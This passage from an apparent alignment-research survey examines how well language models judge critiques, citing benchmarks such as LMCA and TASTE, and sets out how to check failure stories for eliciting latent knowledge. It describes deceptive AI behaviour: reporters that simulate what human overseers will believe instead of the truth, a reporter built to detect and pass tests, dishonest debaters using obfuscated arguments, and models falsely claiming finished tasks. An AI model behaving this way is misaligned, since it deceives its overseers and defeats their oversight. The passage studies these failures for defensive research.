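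An earlier version of the paper defined this condition incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. It measured changes in the probability of each claim given other claims, when it should have used the probability of each claim on its own. Three of the co-authors found the mistake and replaced the definition instead of adding an exception to it.

### Other tests of models as philosophical critics

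In *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026), a model looks for tensions among an expert's claims, and the expert decides whether to withdraw a claim, refine it or reject the challenge. A false alarm takes up only one turn of the conversation and doesn't force the expert to change a claim.

The trial concerned a standard vocabulary for recording where data came from, which the expert had helped edit. The model extracted ten claims from a 350-word passage and raised seven challenges. The passage described an entity as a thing with fixed aspects, and one challenge was to explain what happens when an entity changes. The expert answered that what counts as the same entity depends on the context. This position also grew, from ten claims to 19, but the expert had endorsed every addition.

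Six of the seven challenges matched tensions that the standard's designers had already documented. Allen notes that the trial didn't test whether a model can find problems the expert hadn't considered. The trial was also a single session, with no comparison to show what the expert would have done alone.

In the larger collection gathered by Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, the model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, although the researchers had picked some of them because model judges disagreed about them or rated them too highly. For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers, who were not convinced that the models of the time could reliably help with serious critical thinking. The philosophers found the models too neutral and too passive, and one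 called them "cowardly". Prompting a model for a counterexample addresses the passivity, but the Counterexample Game shows that many of the resulting objections can be bad.

The *AI Philosophy Competition* should soon provide newer evidence. It closed to entries on October 31, 2026, and its judges, who include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves, are due to announce the results at the end of January. The essays must be mostly AI-generated, but entrants may guide the models and choose which essays to submit. The winning essays could therefore show how good a model's best philosophical work is, but not how often a model produces it.

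## Whether models can tell a good objection from a bad one

Suppose a breaker writes a hundred objections to a proposal and five of them are good. A careful reader may need ten minutes for each objection, so having another model do the first sort could save a lot of time. The Counterexample Game isn't encouraging, since its model judge accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as people did, but it tested only one older model on cases about everyday words. Two larger tests now compare many models' judgements with those of experts, and they give quite different impressions.

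### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

To test a judge, researchers need to know which objections are good, and most alignment proposals have no answer key. Cooper and colleagues faced the same difficulty with what they call conceptual questions. Nobody has access to the true answers or to an accepted method for finding them, but people can still make progress by arguing.

One approach is to rate each argument against the text it criticises, without settling the disputed question. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall. Bob could object that in some cases we seem to care about more than consequences, or that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the first objection is more central and the second is harder to dispute. They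 can also agree that the second hardly matters if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases.

Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
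| Clarity | How well a reader who makes an effort can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument (low is good) |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, starting from strength × centrality |

The product of a critique's strength and centrality estimates how much the critique should lower a reader's confidence in the position. Suppose a position holds that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z follows from either, so Z has a 75% chance. A critique that completely refutes X has a strength of 1. It lowers Z to 50%, a loss of one third, so its centrality is 1/3. A critique that only halves the probability of X has a strength of 1/2. It lowers Z to 62.5%, a loss of one sixth, which matches the product 1/2 × 1/3.

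The centrality and strength scores are often ambiguous on their own. For example, a critique might argue that approval voting is bad because it fails some essential test, when in fact the test doesn't matter much. One rater may think the critique is a weak attack on the whole case for approval voting, and give it a centrality of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1. Another may think it successfully makes a minor point, and give it a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 0.9. (These scores are invented.) The product is 0.09 either way, so Cooper and colleagues use only the product when they compare raters.

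The product of centrality and strength also stays the same when a critic adds bad points to a good one. If a critique refutes half of a position and then attacks the other half without success, its centrality rises from 0.5 to 1 and its strength falls from 1 to 0.5. This suits a breaker's judge, because a sound failure story is just as damaging when four bad ones accompany it. The padding does affect the scores on other dimensions.

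Two of the instructions to raters matter particularly for alignment proposals. The first is that if a position is ambiguous, raters should give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. The rural neighbour two miles away would score badly under this rule, because "close" can plausibly stretch that far. The second is that a critique that finds an obvious loophole in an alignment technique should still score highly, even if the author could easily patch the loophole. This fits ARC's worst-case standard, but the rating doesn't measure whether a critique objects to the central idea, which is what Demski most wants from a breaker. A team using this rubric would have to assess separately how easily a builder could repair the proposal.

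### The right conclusion for the wrong reason

Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can't imply a moral conclusion. One position in the dataset is a purported counterexample. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes. A person with no moral views could accept it, and it would be true even if Bertie had no such duty. A better critique in the dataset is of the second premise, which brings in the moral claim because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, her moral beliefs are true too.

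Three experts gave the better critique overall ratings of 0.95 to 1. They gave the mistaken one 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Like the experts, Opus rated the mistaken critique as central, clear, free of padding and focused on one issue. Opus identified the premise as a description of a belief, but still treated the "ought" inside that belief as a moral premise, and rated the critique 0.9 for strength and 1 for correctness.

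Cooper and colleagues measure the distance between a model's ratings and an expert's with the formula

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × correctness + 0.1 × clarity + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue,

where each term stands for the absolute difference between the two ratings. (They use a shorter formula when the expert finds the critique too unclear to rate properly.) Measured against the ratings of Emery Cooper, the main rater, Opus's loss on the mistaken critique is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. Its average over the dataset was 0.24, so this was one of its worst errors. But Cooper and colleagues consider it fairly typical in kind, because the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing models some rated examples led them to reason more thoroughly and avoided some of these errors.

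A critique can correctly conclude that an argument fails but give the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues found that models and people often miss this kind of mistake. Anyone judging stories about how proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) could fail would encounter it constantly.

### How far the experts agree

Tests of how well models judge critiques are only as reliable as the human ratings they use. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's average loss against Cooper's first ratings was 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 experiments. On a separate set of 52 critiques, several raters worked independently and then discussed their differences in meetings for seven or eight hours. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion came to agree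 about its strength, which is good evidence for the approach.

Discussion didn't resolve every disagreement among the raters. For example, one critique targets the position that poverty doesn't make a person less free because only active interference by others can do that. It compares someone born without legs with someone whose legs the government removed at birth, and argues that it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Four raters gave the critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, and they still disagreed after discussion about how convincing the comparison was. The raters also knew each other's work and had plenty of time to develop common standards, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

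### LMCA and the Conceptual Reasoning Index

These figures come from a paper dated September 2025, when the dataset had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. It has since grown into a benchmark called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), with 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings. The topics include philosophy, decision theory and risks from AI. AI safety and decision theory made up a small minority of the items in an early release, but their share was expected to grow, according to the announcement *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*.

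As Epoch AI explains, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Experts don't agree perfectly, so the benchmark's creators estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85.

A correlation measures whether a model's ratings rise and fall with the experts' ratings, so a model that rated every argument 0.2 too high would get the same score as one that didn't. This is harmless for a team that wants to read the five most promising objections out of a hundred, but it matters more if the team wants to know whether any of them is fatal, because a rating of 0.9 might mean very little. Models have had trouble with the size of their ratings. The average overall rating in the 2025 dataset was a bit over 0.3, and only a few of the leading models had a smaller mean squared error than a judge who gave every critique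 that average.

LMCA makes up most of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, calculate as

index = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench.

ACCoRD tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, a model shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions that involve accurate predictions of the model's own behaviour or dealings with near copies of it. A perfect model would score about 100 on both tests, so the highest realistic index score is 0.6 × 85 + 20 + 20 = 91.

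As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best model on many other benchmarks, scored lower, although it answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly. Scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimated that models would start to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

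The index should be a better guide to trends than to any particular judge, because two fifths of it measures things other than rating arguments and results also depend on the prompt. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used up to 747 LMCA critiques per model to test whether a form of training had changed its models' judgement. The original prompt for all seven dimensions isn't public, so the researchers wrote their own, and they warn that their losses aren't comparable with the published ones.

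### One model writes, another rates

LMCA can also test how well a model criticizes a position. One model writes a fourth argument against a position that already has three, each rated by experts. A second model then rates the new argument, using the rubric and the three rated arguments as examples. Cooper and colleagues call these ratings "fairly accurate" but give no figures. Argument writing doesn't yet count towards the index.

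A breaker team could copy this set-up. It would first need a few rated objections to the proposal. According to Cooper and colleagues, an expert takes about five to 15 minutes to rate a critique of a short position, which is little work if the second model then has to sort a hundred candidates. For ELK, the team could use ARC's published counterexamples, but someone would still have to rate them and find some bad objections too, because good examples alone give a judge little help in recognising a bad one.

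Cooper and colleagues found that a model-written critique sometimes makes a correct point, apparently by accident, and then continues in a way that shows the model hasn't understood it. The experts found it hard to decide how much credit to give such critiques. Vague critiques can also be hard to grade, because a rater who already knows a good objection may read it into the text.

### Training a judge

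In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* described an attempt to improve the ratings of Qwen 3.6-27B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, by fine-tuning it on the experts' ratings. The model had to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing any reasoning. Its rating was the average of the digits, weighted by the probability it gave each one. Training moved these probabilities towards the expert's rating, with partial credit for nearby digits.

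They also looked at the critiques in one test set that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Worthless critiques | Number | Mean rating before training | Rated 0.9 or more, before | Rated 0.9 or more, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Suppose the untrained model rates the hundred objections from the start of this section, of which five are good and 95 are worthless, and a person reads every objection rated 0.9 or higher. If all five good objections and 29% of the worthless ones reach that rating, the person has to read about 33 objections to find the five good ones.

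The real proportion would probably be lower, because LMCA's creators chose some of the model-written critiques for their success in misleading model judges. The researchers who trained the judge acknowledge this, but describe the effect as fairly weak because the critiques weren't chosen to fool this particular judge.

Another possible explanation is that models are biased towards fluent, confident writing like their own, and training might only have taught the judge to distrust that style. To check, the researchers had the critiques rewritten. The trained judge kept its advantage on the rewritten versions, and even the untrained model gave them nearly the same ratings as the originals. So the exact wording wasn't responsible, although a confident tone or a familiar structure could survive rewriting and still mislead a judge. When the critiques were translated into Mandarin, the trained judge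 did worse than the untrained one on two of the five test sets, but longer training on one set greatly improved its results in both languages.

A judge could also reach 0% by never giving a high rating. A ranking measure is a better test because it compares two critiques of the same position. It penalises a model for preferring the worse one, in proportion to the gap between the experts' ratings. Training reduced this error on all five test sets and closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. On one set, training for twelve passes through the data instead of three cut the error from 0.111 before training to 0.053. That run used only 262 critiques, so a modest amount of expert work can apparently improve a judge considerably.

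The researchers hope to use such judges to train models that write better arguments, but expect those models to find and exploit the judges' weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues saw this happen in mathematics, where the right answers were known. Some people also object to the goal. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that weakness at conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps current AI systems safe, and that removing it would make scheming more likely.

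### Choosing between research proposals

Models' judgement looks much worse in the second test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, which describe experiments rather than theoretical training methods like those in ELK.

Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. At first they agreed only 53% of the time about which of two proposals was better, barely more than chance. They then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. When Baig and colleagues kept only the revised preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion agreed with 68% of them. Averaging the partners' original scores didn't raise agreement, so the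 discussions must have done more than combine the partners' scores.

The final benchmark also excluded pairs of proposals whose scores differed by less than two points. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated 77% agreement from other researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred choice 60% of the time. The other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%.

Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's 60% is at the top of the range expected from luck. With 19 models in the test, one of them might well score that high by luck. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as the researchers let it reason for longer, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Its lead over the other models means little, because Kimi K3, at 59%, got only about one pair fewer right.

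Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points on average. Models also paid too much attention to the question a proposal was meant to answer, although they were instructed to judge the idea itself. Hiding the question raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The sample is small, but the result suggests that anyone sorting failure stories could take the easy precaution of hiding the breaker's prompt from the judge.

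Baig and colleagues also asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more novel and easier to carry out. The models' overall preferences closely followed their answers about importance, but those answers hardly predicted the researchers' choices. The models' answers about novelty predicted the researchers' choices much better (correlations between 0.36 and 0.51), but had almost no connection with the models' own preferences. The novelty answers apparently contained useful information that those preferences didn't reflect. This supports Cooper and colleagues' practice of asking about separate dimensions as well as asking for an overall rating.

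### Why the two benchmarks give different pictures

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, well above the 0 expected from random guessing. It got 51% on TASTE, which is indistinguishable from the 50% expected by chance.

Part of the explanation is that the judges have to decide different things. An LMCA critique targets a fixed text, and a careful reader can often see whether it succeeds. Choosing between two research projects involves predicting what the experiments would find and how much the results would matter. When Baig and colleagues classified 129 disagreements between their researchers, 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. LMCA was designed to avoid as many of these questions as possible.

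LMCA also contains more clues unrelated to the quality of the argument. Cooper and colleagues warn that the long critiques they wrote are almost always strong and the model-written ones are disproportionately weak, so a model could do fairly well by recognising who wrote each critique. This is impossible on TASTE, because one model wrote every proposal and polished it into the same format.

The labels differ in quality too. Cooper and her colleagues spent a long time agreeing on what each score meant, whereas each TASTE label is a single researcher's preference, which the models had to predict. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own opinions instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%. Changes of this size are hard to interpret with so few pairs, and TASTE does not establish that models lack research judgement.

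Assessing a failure story about an ELK proposal requires both kinds of judgement. For example, one objection is that a reporter could hide messages in its choice of words. A judge has to check whether the proposal leaves the reporter free to choose its wording, which is a question about the text, like those in LMCA. The judge also has to estimate whether a reporter could hide enough information in a few fixed answers, with a realistic amount of computation. This is closer to the predictions that divided the TASTE researchers, and ARC could only assume an answer. A model judge is therefore more likely to be useful for discarding stories that misread the proposal than for deciding whether training would produce the system they describe.

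## How to check a proposed failure story

Someone who receives a dozen failure stories from a model needs a routine for checking them. It makes sense to begin with what a careful reading can settle and to leave predictions about training for later, since people and models are both worse at those:

1. Does the story keep to the proposal's assumptions?
2. Does the proposal already handle it?
3. Would training really favour the bad behaviour?
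4. Is the result unambiguously bad?
5. Does the story survive the cheapest repair?

A story that fails only the last check is still a counterexample, although the builder may be able to answer it in a sentence. The breaker has to fix or drop a story that fails any other check.

### A story that looks sound

Take the proposal in which a trusted operator runs the vault, stages tampering to fool the people watching the video, and then labels what really happened. The following failure story is invented, but a model could easily write something like it:

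People label all the training episodes, so a reporter that predicts what people will conclude from the video can match every label. Training produces that reporter. Later, the vault's AI sends old footage through the camera while a thief takes the diamond. The predictor must model the switch to predict the video correctly, so it represents the fact that the diamond is gone. The reporter predicts that people will see a diamond, so it answers that the diamond is safe.

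The story keeps to the proposal's assumptions because it doesn't need a dishonest operator or wrong labels. The ending is clearly bad, and the predictor has the information that shows this. But the story fails the second check because it uses "people" for both the viewers and the operator, and only the operator labels the episodes.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the operator fools the viewers in 2,000 of 10,000 episodes and the predictor in 100. A reporter that predicts the viewers' conclusions gets 2,000 labels wrong, while the direct translator gets 100 wrong. The proposal is designed to penalise this reporter, so training wouldn't favour it, and the story also fails the third check.

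A judge who rated the story as a whole might well accept it, since most of it is correct. A judge who rejected it without giving a reason would not help the breaker fix it. If the judge names the failed check, the breaker can replace the simulated viewer with a simulated person who looks for every trick a human could think of, which is the counterexample ARC used against this proposal.

### Checks without a clear answer

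The entries to the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) contest include harder cases. Some entrants proposed training the reporter in simulations, where the designers know the truth about everything, and hoped it would stay truthful in the real world. ARC objected that nobody can build a wide enough range of realistic simulations. In Demski's terms, this objection is an attack on an assumption rather than strictly a counterexample, and a judge should label it that way instead of discarding it.

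The third check can depend on how much computation the bad behaviour needs. In another entry, a second model compresses the predictor's internal state before the reporter sees it. The compressed state has enough information to answer many questions but too little to reconstruct the video, which should make it hard for the reporter to predict what a viewer would believe. ARC's counterexample is a compressor that simulates the viewer itself, computes which worlds the viewer would consider possible, and encodes one of them. The simplest way to do this is to list every possible world, which no real model could do. ARC acknowledged that it wasn't clear whether the counterexample was feasible, and said that assuming there are shortcuts that need little computation was a further pessimistic assumption.

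For the fourth check, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a model understands a question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean. They also say it would be very promising to reach a proposal against which breakers can find only cases that might be mistakes, and no definite failure. A long list of stories with doubtful endings could therefore be mildly good news for the builder.

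The last check is easier to apply if the judge writes the repair down. In one prize-winning entry, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, faster on each attempt, until the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator's answers hardly change between attempts, but the human simulator suddenly switches from "gone" to "safe". The entry therefore penalises reporters whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little. ARC replied that the predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, where adding the word "not" is a small change with a large effect. The obvious repair is to make the predictor use a smoother representation. ARC's objection still applies, because a tiny change in a ball's momentum can make a sudden difference to where the ball is a few seconds later.

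### What a lenient judge's approval is worth

A team with hundreds of stories will want a model to apply these checks first. The Counterexample Game gives some idea of how far to trust the result. Five people and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the same 60 counterexamples, which makes 300 pairs of verdicts:

| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus accepts | 84 | 96 | 180 |
| Opus rejects | 12 | 108 | 120 |
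| Total | 96 | 204 | 300 |

If we treat the person's verdict as correct, 84 of the 180 counterexamples the judge accepts are valid (47%). The judge accepts 84 of the 96 valid counterexamples (88%), but also 96 of the 204 invalid ones (47%). It is therefore better at avoiding missed counterexamples than at saving people's time.

The judge's approval is weaker evidence of validity when valid counterexamples are rare. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 candidates are valid and the judge's error rates stay the same. It would then accept about 88 valid candidates and 424 invalid ones, so only about 17% of those it accepts would be valid.

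A second judge with the same error rates would help if its errors were independent of the first judge's. Among the original 300 verdicts, both judges would accept about

96 × 0.875² ≈ 74 valid and 204 × 0.47² ≈ 45 invalid,

which raises the valid share from 47% to about 62%. With only 10% valid candidates, two judges would raise it from 17% to 28%. It would take four independent judges, all in agreement, to get above half, and together they would reject about 41% of the valid candidates.

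Two language models are unlikely to make independent errors. If the second judge accepts 70% of the invalid counterexamples that the first accepted, instead of 47%, the share of accepted counterexamples that are valid rises only to about 52%. If the second judge always agrees with the first, that share stays at 47%.

These figures are rough because the people often disagreed with one another and the judge's leniency varied. Opus accepted only 17–30% of the attacks in the last five rounds of self-play, although a judge that accepts 47% of invalid counterexamples should accept at least that share of any batch. A team should therefore have people check a sample from each batch instead of relying on one estimate.

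A judge's explanation may not help much in deciding whether to trust the judge. Drucker and Mahowald report that Opus was more lenient than people, even though it almost always quoted the definition and proposed refinements, while people often wrote little more than "classic!" or "seems totally fine". Opus did better at rating how important each counterexample was, from a trivial edge case to a fundamental flaw. Its ratings correlated at 0.59 with the people's combined ratings, compared with 0.23 to 0.52 between pairs of people. Ratings like these could help a team decide which accepted stories to read first.

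### Replies from builders and other experts

A builder has more reason than anyone else to find the weak step in a failure story. One of the contest's winning ideas is to train a series of gradually more capable predictors, each with its own reporter, and require each reporter to differ only slightly from the one before. The earliest predictors are simple enough that direct translation should be easy, and small updates might then keep the later reporters honest.

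In the breaker's story, a predictor may start using a second, completely different way of modelling the world. In the Game of Life, for example, it might go from tracking objects to tracking individual cells. An honest reporter would then need a whole new translation at once, and adding a human simulator for the new part could be simpler than that. A builder could answer that the predictor might contain its own translator between the two models, which the reporter could reuse. In its counterexample, ARC rules this out by assuming that the predictor improves more by refining the new model than by learning to translate.

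The story survives, but it now needs an assumption that wasn't stated at first. Listing these assumptions shows how much has to be true for the story to hold. If a builder can't find a good answer, that doesn't prove the story is right, since the builder may not have thought of one yet.

Discussion among several experts is a broader check. It led Cooper and colleagues' raters to agree much more closely, but experts can also agree because they have adopted the same mistake. ARC wrote the rules for its own contest and still acknowledged making many fuzzy judgement calls and applying slightly different standards in the contest's two halves.

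### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Two models could also debate a failure story in front of a weaker judge, with one defending it and the other looking for its worst step. The danger is an obfuscated argument, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines as one with a flaw that neither debater has enough computing power to find. In older forms of debate, a dishonest debater can use such an argument to force a draw.

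Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* illustrates the problem with RSA-2048, a huge number known to be the product of smaller primes that nobody has found. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always identify a false one could find the factors by trying different values of X.

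They don't think this example would fool a careful judge, because finding the factors is so obviously harder than showing that they exist. They were more worried by their experiments, in which people debated physics questions. To defend a wrong answer, a debater would choose a supporting claim that sounded reasonable and had about a 50% chance of being true, then defend that claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the argument would almost certainly contain a false claim, but neither side would know where.

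Honest arguments could look much the same. One pair already had about 30 claims each when less than half the argument was written out. The largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if checking random steps would probably reveal a fatal problem. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a judge checks 50. If a single flawed step is enough to ruin the argument, the judge has a 5% chance of finding it. If it takes 100 flawed steps, the chance of finding at least one is over 99%. Many failure stories are closer to the first case because they are chains in which every step matters. However, a story of a page or two may be short enough to check in full.

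Prover-estimator debate, the repair by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, can reject a correct argument that is too delicate. If the breaker must prove that a proposal fails, the debate can therefore reject a correct but delicate failure story, and the bad proposal survives. It is safer to make the builder prove that the proposal withstands the story.

### Making the story happen on a small scale

Researchers can test some failure stories with a toy experiment, a small system in which they know the truth and the bad behaviour could actually occur. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that would suit such an experiment. A model learns from an engineer's accurate labels to say whether code is correct. It then judges code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If it calls this code correct although it can detect the bugs, it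 has learned to predict the engineer's labels instead of reporting what it knows.

Researchers could test a newer method in a similar way. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under oversight of varying quality and tells it which quality applies. The aim is for the model to answer as an ideal evaluator would want, even though no such evaluator took part in training. ARC received a similar proposal in 2022, in which each label carried a number showing how careful the evaluator was. ARC worried that a model might learn what labels with each number usually look like, and behave badly when given a number it had never seen. To check for this, researchers could train a small model on five evaluators with planted blind spots, then ask it for the answers a much better evaluator would give on cases that all five get wrong.

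Experiments on this scale are getting cheaper. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents test training methods on small models. Each method took about 30 minutes to train, and each agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run. The agents had to describe each method before they saw its results, so they couldn't change the explanation afterwards. Chen and colleagues also used tests the agents hadn't seen, and tried the best methods on models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods the agents had tuned on a single benchmark didn't generalise. A breaker's team could take a similar precaution by writing down what the failure story predicts before running any experiments.

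If a toy experiment produces the bad behaviour, it shows that training can lead to that behaviour, at least in a setup the researchers may have designed to encourage it. If the behaviour doesn't appear, the story may still be right about a more capable predictor, so under ARC's worst-case standard the result isn't enough to reject the story.

### Writing the story as mathematics

Formalising a failure story forces a breaker to state the story's assumptions exactly. Friedl and colleagues formalised the human simulator. They describe the world as a network of causes, with an evaluator that rewards the answers it thinks are most likely to be true. They call a reporter that predicts the evaluator's beliefs an evaluation simulator.

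A proof shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally will be an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, as long as the method doesn't favor some models over others that perform equally well.

Putting the invented story about the operator into this form would reveal its mistake at once, because the breaker would have to identify the evaluator, who is the operator, not the viewers.

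Builders can also use the condition about having no preference to decide where to look for a repair. A penalty on a reporter's complexity favors some models over others, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. ARC's argument against that penalty relies on a mismatch between human and machine concepts, but Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the model think in terms of the same variables. Their proof therefore supports the failure story with no preference between models, but it can't settle ARC's story about the penalty.

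A theorem can also rest on a bad definition, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues' first version did.

### When reviewers share the same errors

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), argues that problems like these could make automated alignment research dangerously misleading, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. The paper is concerned with what it calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and which people systematically misjudge. Deciding whether training would favour a bad reporter is a good example.

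Training a model to win human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. The model may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Copies of a model share their weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. They can also produce more work than people have time to review, and eventually their arguments may become too hard for people to follow.

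Errors can also mislead researchers who combine results. Ten papers that each suggest a system is safe could all be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. Similarly, judges could wrongly reject a whole set of failure stories if they all assumed, for example, that gradient descent wouldn't find a certain kind of reporter.

In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity persuaded them otherwise. In alignment, somebody might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

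Bowkis and colleagues don't think more careful discussion among reviewers will be enough. They also doubt debate in its current forms, because it has no good way to combine uncertain claims that may be wrong for the same reason. Even after a toy experiment, someone still has to judge how well its result applies to the system in question.

The paper makes an argument but doesn't measure how often such errors escape review. It acknowledges that the current failures it cites, such as models claiming to have finished impossible coding tasks, are mostly easy to catch. It also suggests ways to get better evidence. In one, a model hides errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. The same test would work with failure stories.

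Carlsmith agrees that conceptual research is the hardest kind to evaluate. People can only evaluate it by thinking and arguing, and long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest that this doesn't work very well. He is more hopeful about automating alignment research as a whole, partly because the first goal is only to match the best human researchers. Work at that level should be much easier to evaluate than a superintelligence's. Companies also have strong reasons to develop ways to evaluate difficult work by AI, because other fields need them too.

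He mainly hopes to automate the research that experiments can check, then use a great deal of it to improve everything else. Automated researchers could test many forms of debate and other oversight, study how models generalise, and develop tools for looking inside them. Those tools might show whether a model is honestly trying to do good research, which would help when its output is hard to judge.

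Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it, not by how abstract it is. Relativity doesn't count, because physicists could test its predictions. By this definition, a failure story stops being purely conceptual once someone finds an experiment or proof that can test it.

Carlsmith differs from Bowkis and colleagues mainly over how much the need to interpret experiments limits this plan. Carlsmith regards interpretation as a normal part of science, since rival explanations usually make further predictions. That seems right for a claim such as "this penalty makes small networks prefer the human simulator", which researchers can test repeatedly. The worry of Bowkis and colleagues applies more strongly to claims about a superhuman predictor, because researchers can't test those directly until such a predictor exists, and by then a mistake could be very harmful.

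## Whether models find new objections or repeat known ones

The counterexample to the invariant subspace problem and the attack on HAWK were both new, and a computer could confirm that both worked. Models can therefore make discoveries where checking is mechanical. It is harder to tell whether a good objection to an ELK proposal is new. ARC published the ELK report in 2021 and the results of its contest the following year, and people have discussed them on public forums ever since. Current models have probably trained on all of this, including the counterexamples. If a model objects to a complexity penalty because translation may be more complex than simulating a person, its answer would look the same whether it had worked out the objection or remembered it.

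A model can easily retell a known objection with new details, such as by replacing the fake screen in the story with a hologram, so new details don't show that the objection itself is new. A match with the literature doesn't prove that the model recalled the objection either, since people often reach the same objection independently. In Allen's *Elenchus* trial, six of the model's seven challenges matched tensions that experts had already documented, and the model could have either recalled these or found them independently.

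Whether a model found an objection itself or repeated a known one helps predict how it will do on a proposal that survives every known objection. A builder whose proposal has just failed needn't care which it was.

### Four grades of novelty

| Grade | What the breaker does | Example from ELK |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Repeats a published counterexample to the same proposal | The human simulator, with a hologram in place of the fake screen |
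| Known objection, new proposal | Sees that a published counterexample also defeats a proposal it wasn't written for | Against trusting several reporters when they agree: they may all be human simulators |
| Variant with a new mechanism | Keeps the familiar bad behaviour but adds a way around a new safeguard | A human simulator that detects when someone is testing it |
| New objection | Finds a different reason for the system to go wrong | A predictor that gets help from another AI by describing an invented world |

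The last two examples come from the Alignment Research Center's replies to contest entries. One entry tests the reporter by interfering with the predictor. The tester picks an alternative answer, such as that the diamond was stolen, and finds the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter give that answer. The predictor then redoes the rest of its computation, and people judge whether the reporter's other answers still make sense.

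ARC's counterexample is a reporter that acts as a human simulator and checks one fixed part of the predictor's state. While that part looks normal, the reporter simulates a viewer as usual. If someone has altered it, the reporter decodes the alteration as a description of the alternative under test and simulates a viewer answering questions about that alternative. Altering this part is the smallest change available, so the test always uses it and the reporter always passes.

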